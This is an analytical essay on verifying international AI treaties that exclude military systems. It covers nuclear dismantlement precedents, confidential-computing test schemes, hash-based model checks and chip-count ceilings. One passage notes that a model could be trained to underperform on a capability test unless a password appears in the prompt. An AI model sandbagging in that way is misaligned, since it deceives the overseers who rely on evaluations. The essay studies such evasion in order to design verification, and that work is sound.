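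A second exercise, in December 2010, went less smoothly. British hosts received Norwegian inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the container was made, so the inspectors could not judge whether someone could fool the detector. The Norwegians left with an incomplete picture of the site and no suitable plan for inspecting it.

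The host's helpfulness therefore mattered a great deal, even though the barrier was supposed to reduce the need for trust. Confidence also proved easy to disrupt in a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Reistad and Elbahtimy expect complete confidence to be very hard to reach, if it is possible at all, because the host must always withhold something.

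### Why neither side trusts the box

The host fears that the device will record or transmit secrets, while the inspector fears that it will show green regardless of what is in the container. Each has reason to distrust a device that the other has been alone with, because the other could have altered it.

Under the Trilateral Initiative, the inspected country would have built the equipment and certified that it could not be used for spying. The IAEA would have had to trust a "pass" from a machine made by the state it was checking. Its usual ways of authenticating equipment would not work under these restrictions, and Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task. Inspectors were to have plutonium samples that should pass and other samples that should fail. These would expose a crudely rigged machine, but a more sophisticated one might give correct results for the samples and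 false results only for the real components.

Inspectors cannot take the machine home afterwards and pull it apart, because it has handled secret readings. The British and Norwegian engineers partly solved this problem by designing the device together and building it from ordinary commercial parts in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one that was removed. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. The engineers also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version was easier to check. In the 2009 exercise, however, the teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment.

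Researchers have since developed physical tests that show a warhead is genuine without ever recording its design. These tests often need specialised hardware and allow only limited one-time measurements, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). American treaties with Moscow concentrated on destroying missiles and bombers, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) still describes checking the warheads themselves as a long-standing challenge. Proposals to use the same method for AI therefore rely on promising research rather than an established inspection practice.

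### A data centre that can prove what it did

The most detailed proposal for AI is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by a group led from Oxford. The group assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for work involving state secrets, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work. They therefore designed their proposal for the systems that a national security exclusion normally leaves out.

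Their aim is "verifiable confidential computing", which would let a state hide what it had done on its computers from everyone else but later prove that it had done exactly what it said and nothing else. In 2025 they knew of no system that achieved this, but thought existing hardware could come close.

Inspectors from both governments first check which machines the state's data centre contains and how they are connected. Sensors then monitor the equipment for tampering. While the state trains or runs its models, the equipment produces a stream of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the data. The rival government receives these hashes but not the data itself.

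For a check, the state sends the encrypted data to a second data centre. A neutral country or an international body runs this centre, and both governments have inspected it too. The machines there decrypt the data, compute the hashes again and compare them with the ones the rival already holds. If the state has altered the data, the hashes will not match. The machines then run the rival's tests on the data, send the result to both governments and delete what the state supplied.

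The AI chips in the state's own data centre could produce the hashes. Recent chips such as Nvidia's H100 offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on each other's private data and see only the result. But an advanced chip is so complex that nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it. A Chinese inspector could not rule out a hidden back door in an American chip, just as the IAEA could not be sure of a detector built by the state under inspection. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in attaching separate equipment to the network cables. This equipment could use older, simpler chips that the two governments could inspect or make together, and it might be ready after several months of focused work.

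The neutral data centre may be the harder part. Construction could begin at once, but the group concedes that the security problems have "no publicly-known robust solutions". The building would hold one country's secret models and another's secret tests, so every capable intelligence service would want to break in. Each government might insist on being able to wipe the machines at a moment's notice. Commercial confidential computing was built for companies that share a cloud service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between the protection it offers and what would be needed against a state with access to the machines.

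### Testing a secret model

A treaty could limit how skilled military models are at breaking into computer networks. The governments might agree on a test with 100 simulated networks, which a model would pass if it broke into no more than 20.

The state first hashes the model's weights together with a long random number and gives the hash to its rival. The random number is needed in case the secret model is an unchanged copy of a public one. Without it, the rival could hash every open-weight model it had downloaded and look for a match.

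The state then sends the encrypted weights and the random number to the neutral data centre. The machines there check that the two together produce the promised hash, then load the model and run the test. The model breaks into 12 networks. Both governments receive the word "pass", and the machines delete the weights. The rival does not learn that the score was 12, how large the model is or what the army trained it on.

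Because the score stays hidden, the rival cannot tell whether a model passed comfortably or by luck. If the tasks are independent, a model that would break into 25 per cent of such networks on average has about a 15 per cent chance of scoring 20 or less. A longer test would reduce that risk. Repeating the test with different pass marks could reveal the score, because each answer can halve the range of possible scores, and seven answers are enough to find the exact score out of 100. The treaty would therefore have to fix the pass mark and the number of attempts in advance.

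Even one answer can reveal too much if the question is badly chosen. For example, if a test fails a model only when it contains the location of a certain submarine, the result would leak a military secret. The state that owns the model will therefore want to read the test before it runs. But that state could then train its model to pass, so its rival will want to keep at least some of the questions secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two governments inspect the testing code together and use further automated checks on whatever remains hidden.

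They also consider human assessors, who would look at selected material inside the building and report a single yes or no. Because nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, the most extreme version would have assessors live and work in isolation for years afterwards. The group thinks this would be unworkable in most cases.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass shows that the weights behind one hash stayed within the limit under the test conditions, but not that the army uses those weights. The state could submit last year's model and run a stronger one. The initialization problem recurs here because a hash, though far better than glitter at proving that an object has not changed, cannot prove that the state presented the right object. To check that, the rival would need hashes from the computers that run the army's models, so the inspections and sensors would still have to reach a classified site.

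A pass also does not show that the model performed as well as it could. This makes AI harder to check than plutonium. A host can shield plutonium or substitute something else, but cannot change the gamma rays it emits. Engineers could train a model to fail at hacking unless the prompt contained a password, and remove that behavior later. Outside tools are a further problem. Harack and colleagues accept that their method cannot by itself verify work that relies on tools such as the internet, through which data could enter or leave unnoticed. A military model connected to live databases would have to be tested without them, so the result would be weaker evidence of what the system can do in service.

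Finally, a pass cannot rule out a second model, so the rival would have to look for one by other means, such as checking whether all the country's AI chips are accounted for.

One of the Oxford proposals would make it harder to switch models or keep an untested copy. Hardware in an inspected data centre would encrypt each newly trained model with one key from each government, so the state that trained it could not use it before the test. If the model passed, the rival state would hand over its key. This might be acceptable for a commercial model, but for a military one it would give a country's main rival the power to delay a new system. It is hard to imagine a defence ministry agreeing to that in a crisis.

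### Prototypes and measurements of leakage

Researchers have started working on parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a group of AI computers and the outside world. The taps hash everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand that the original data behind any hash be sent to a protected facility for checking. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if the state can match its declared work to all the recorded traffic, the auditor can be satisfied that those computers did nothing else. The method would not reveal anything about computers without taps.

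Repeating a computation to check it has been difficult because AI chips do many low-precision calculations at once, and small rounding differences can change the result. Harack and colleagues worried that a state could smuggle data out in the last few digits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely removes this difficulty for models that are answering requests. It finds that with modern software, a checker can reproduce the results exactly by knowing certain settings, such as how many requests the computer was handling together. Recording that number adds almost no overhead. The checker can then count any difference as a failure, because the state can no longer blame rounding.

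A state could still blame any anomaly on a broken machine. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that cheating becomes more attractive if this excuse always works, and that the agreement will collapse if the state's rival treats every malfunction as cheating. It proposes using tests to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing beforehand how to investigate anomalies until faults can be distinguished from violations. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes how to fit a complete system of this kind to existing data centres, but it is a working paper meant partly to find out where researchers disagree.

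A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical alternative that shows a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. It might remove the need for the neutral building. In 2025 Harack and colleagues considered such proofs impractical at scale because they needed enormous amounts of computing. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that they can be used to verify the training of the most advanced models. The paper addresses rules based on how much computing went into a model, which currently depend on developers' own reports. Such a proof would help a government that wanted to know how large a secret model was, but it would not replace a test of what the model could do.

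Daley also cites a study of "minimal disclosure" that measured the information leaking from six narrowly defined verification tasks and found a way to reduce it. He does not report how much leakage remained. He still has doubts about a whole inspection system, because a hostile state could combine repeated results with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements.

### The doubts about weapons

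In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, for which they expected the same five years to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited". Weapons move, often operate out of contact, and contain secrets besides their software, and revealing a weapon's location may be enough to get it destroyed.

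One proposal would keep a military computer's location secret. Inspectors would check and seal a small data centre built into a shipping container, and the army would then take it wherever it liked. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody had opened it. But a rival might set off electromagnetic pulses or small earthquakes in several places and work out the container's position from when its sensors reacted. The army would also have to bring the container back to the inspectors to repair a faulty chip.

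The group calls the idea highly speculative and doubts whether armies would agree to detailed hashing of what their computers do. It thinks much cruder totals could still reassure a rival. The container would suit a model that analyses satellite pictures or plans supply routes, because it can run anywhere with a network connection, but a drone that has to choose its own targets when the enemy jams its radio must carry its model on board.

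## Counting chips to limit what the excluded part can hide

Inspectors cannot test a secret model without some access to the model or to the computers that run it. If a government refuses both, its rival can still try to estimate what the excluded part could do. Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips working for weeks or months, and chips, unlike weights, cannot be copied. A rival that knows roughly how many chips an army has can estimate the largest model the army could have trained, much as Mian and colleagues estimated how much plutonium India's uninspected reactors could make.

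### The largest model a site could train

Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For a given set of chips, the number is:

training operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so in practice they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they reach, and 40 per cent is a reasonable figure for a large run.

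Venado, the classified supercomputer that runs OpenAI's o3, has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory does not give their speed on AI work, but they belong to the same generation as Nvidia's H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the H100's speed at 990 trillion operations a second. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. (Aaron Scher also wrote the earlier report with Thiergart.) If Venado trained a single model for 90 days and did nothing else, it could perform:

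2,560 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little below 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risks. Venado would need about 114 days to reach it. Chips run faster when they work with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic in some of their estimates, which roughly doubles the H100's speed. At that speed, Venado would reach 1.6 × 10²⁵ in the same 90 days. So even with an exact count of the chips, the compute estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

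Los Alamos built Venado for scientific research, so the figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of what the laboratory has done. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Venado could perform that many in about five weeks, so the limit is still fairly high.

A facility with 100,000 newer chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. It would pass the EU threshold in a day and a half. Leading companies seldom publish how much computing they used to train their newest models, so outsiders can only roughly compare this total with what the most advanced models of 2026 required. Two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The facility could train more than 100 models of that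 size in the 90 days.

The American government will soon have far more capacity than Venado provides. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on data centres for government customers, with construction starting in 2026. It expected to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud services, the last of which handles sensitive but unclassified work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100s, which could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Many agencies will share the capacity, so nobody is likely to use all of it on one model, and the total combines classified and unclassified services without giving the share of each.

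Los Alamos planned to install another AI machine in 2026 for basic scientific research. Venado began in much the same way, so a count of military chips has to allow for civilian machines that are later moved to military use.

### Four checks and six ways to make them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and four colleagues, explains how inspectors might account for all large-scale AI computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Organisations would declare the chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the owners did the work they declared, that this work complied with the rules, that known data centres ran no large undeclared jobs, and that there were no hidden data centres. A cheat would exploit the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues judge the whole system by the strength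 of that check.

The third check depends on compute accounting. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a record of what its chips did, inspectors verify the record, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Small errors in this accounting matter a great deal at a large site. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of those hours, the remaining 1.1 million or so are enough for roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

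Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, when complete, could carry out all four checks on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved software and sign a record of their work | Chips that resist tampering by a state, and a way to confirm that their makers added no back doors |
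| Network taps | Separate devices read the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Software that can make the comparison and, for the most thorough version, new networking hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs, which should match the declared work | Possibly millions of sensors, better predictions of what each job should look like, and secure computers for rerunning samples |
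| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Safe channels, regular meetings between staff and inspectors, and people willing to speak |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Access to staff and agreed limits on the questions |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Capable agencies, but little or no cooperation from the other side |

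The three technical layers are a long way from ready. Hardware security has a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. If existing AI chips prove too weak, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

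A national security exclusion changes this ranking. Taps and sensors have to be installed inside the data centre, and someone has to check that the chips are genuine, so a government can block the first three layers by refusing to admit inspectors. Interviews also need its permission. A soldier who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors would normally be committing a serious crime, and a civilian-only agreement would not protect the soldier because the project would not violate it. The only remaining layer is intelligence, which states already collect.

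A count of chips can come from people outside a secret project. The engineers who install the cooling in a military data centre, for example, may know its size without knowing what the computers do. Secret projects also involve many people on the inside. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. But an army can vet its staff and tell each of them very little, and Baker and colleagues expect fewer people to need to know as AI takes over more of the research.

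### Counting from the factory

A rival could also estimate the number of military chips by subtraction, without inspecting any military site. If a country has acquired a million chips and inspectors find 900,000 in its civilian data centres, its army can have at most 100,000. The remainder will also include broken and lost chips, so this maximum will be somewhat too high unless inspectors watch old chips being destroyed, as the draft treaty requires.

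Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of them. Three companies make the special memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A secret factory is therefore unlikely for some years, although China is developing its own supply chain.

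The chips that companies have already sold are a much bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect that researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, five times as many as the facility with 100,000 newer chips.

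Even some of the traced chips are in places a rival could not check. A chip known to belong to Amazon could serve online shoppers or an intelligence agency, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s there.

Searching for data centres can narrow the gap, but it only works for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs a large water-cooling plant, which looks out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. Cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study. In that study, a program examining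 satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it, though intelligence agencies may do better.

A site may also be harder to detect if a government is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and even the smallest could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, three times the EU threshold. Some researchers have suggested that a state could also hide chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) took up the idea when it was still unclear whether underwater data centres could be large enough to train a leading model, and nobody had seriously investigated how easily a rival could detect them. Few companies have built data centres under water, as Baker and colleagues point out, so a state that hired one would give its rival's spies an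 obvious place to look.

Many excluded sites are in the open, so the rival can estimate their chip counts from the power supply and cooling. But a small system could be hard to notice this way. The chips in Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, would need only about 2.5 megawatts at a kilowatt each, and they are publicly known mainly because the laboratory issued a press release.

A count that starts late still improves with time. Chips usually stay useful for only a few years, so if inspectors track every new chip, a secret stock from before the agreement gradually matters less.

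### Military chips in the main proposals

Scher and Thiergart propose to "exclude compute facilities incapable of supporting large training runs", whoever owns them, and would judge this by the type or number of chips. A small military cluster might be excluded because of its limited capacity, not because it is military. They also warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

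Baker and colleagues include "military limits" among the rules that inspectors might verify. A treaty could "restrict frontier models specialized for military purposes", perhaps by limiting the use of weapons data in training. Their four checks do not allow for a military exemption, because they cannot show that all large-scale computing complies unless the declarations cover all of it.

The draft treaty is the most detailed. Article V applies to "all covered chip clusters", meaning any with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, governments would have to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the type, number and location of the chips. The article makes no exception for armies or intelligence agencies.

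Article VII(5) of the draft lets inspectors use different methods at different sites depending on "their sensitivity as relevant to national security", and the most sensitive might have "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". In their notes, Scher and colleagues accept that armies may not want any monitoring, but they insist that somebody must still verify that military data centres are not being used for dangerous AI work, so the clause allows lighter checks but no exemption. They admit that differing rules could damage the agreement if other countries thought the rules unfair.

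Another clause, in Article X, might protect military sites more effectively. It lets inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block visits to its own bases, which could work much like an exemption for the two countries that matter most.

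The limits on training are stricter. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, and anything above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Pentagon would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train even a modest model of its own. Either defence ministry seems very unlikely to accept that.

An early stage of the same plan looks more realistic for a civilian-only agreement. Before any limits took effect, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centres, but leave out weights and algorithms. The START I treaty of 1991 is a nuclear precedent. Under it, Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

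Baker and colleagues argue that declaring who owns the chips is less sensitive than declaring what the chips do. That is probably right, but a list of locations would still raise Daley's worry about exposing national security sites. A single national total would reveal less and would be enough to calculate a ceiling, but it would be much harder to check, because inspectors could compare it only with what remained after they had counted the civilian chips.

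### Data centres with civilian and military customers

Subtraction works only if each chip is clearly civilian or clearly military, but a cloud company can rent the same chips to a bank and an army at different times of day. Suppose inspectors can examine the civilian work at a facility with 100,000 of the newer chips, but not the military work, which takes up 30 per cent of the facility's time. The military work alone could amount to nearly 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Inspectors would also have to rely on the company's figure for the military share unless they had some way to measure it.

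The simplest solution is to give military customers their own chips, in rooms that inspectors can count from outside. Classified networks already have to be separate from the public internet, so this would change little for them. Separation would cost more for unclassified military work such as logistics, which can run on ordinary commercial servers. For a similar reason, the draft treaty asks governments to avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, although Scher and colleagues concede that mixing is common and that separation may not be worth the trouble.

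If a company refused to separate its customers, a cautious rival would have to treat the whole facility as military. The ceiling would then rise by the full 6 × 10²⁶, and the civilian inspections there would not lower it.

### Better training methods

A ceiling measured in operations also becomes less useful each year. Scher and colleagues cite a study finding that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability had been falling by a factor of three a year. On that trend, a run of 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations two years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes 7 × 10²⁵ today. The rival would have to recalculate what Venado could do even if nobody had added a chip.

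Progress can also come in jumps. The same study estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed for training sevenfold. If a military laboratory kept such a discovery secret, its rival would keep using the public rate of progress and badly underestimate what the laboratory's chips could do. The draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient training to prevent this, but a civilian-only agreement could hardly impose that restriction on an army.

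### Why modified copies escape the count

An army that already has a copy of a commercial model needs very few chips to change it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight in the model and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose an army takes a model with 50 billion weights and trains it further on a billion tokens of intelligence reports, which would fill several thousand books. That takes:

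6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁰ operations

Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would finish in about 13 hours. Venado could in principle do it in five minutes. No plausible count of a major power's chips would be accurate enough to rule this out. Even the draft treaty, with its very low threshold, would not require the army to declare a cluster of only 16 chips.

Some changes, such as long training by trial and error to make a model better at breaking into networks, need much more computing. The draft treaty would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for a new one. Scher and colleagues chose a separate limit because companies had already released the weights of many powerful models, and governments could no longer stop people from using them but might still prevent large modifications. Venado could reach that limit in little more than a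 day. Sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing, partly because inspectors would otherwise have to intrude on much smaller machines. They accept that small models may be enough for narrow military tasks and that a leading model might be dangerous even when its owner runs it on a small scale. Counting chips also would not reveal whether someone had removed a model's refusals or connected it to a weapons database.

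A reliable count of an army's chips would let a rival work out the maximum number of copies of a model the army could run at once, even if the rival didn't know which model it was using. A handful of analysts can share a few chips, but thousands of AI agents searching foreign networks day and night would need far more, and the army couldn't use those chips to train a new model at the same time.
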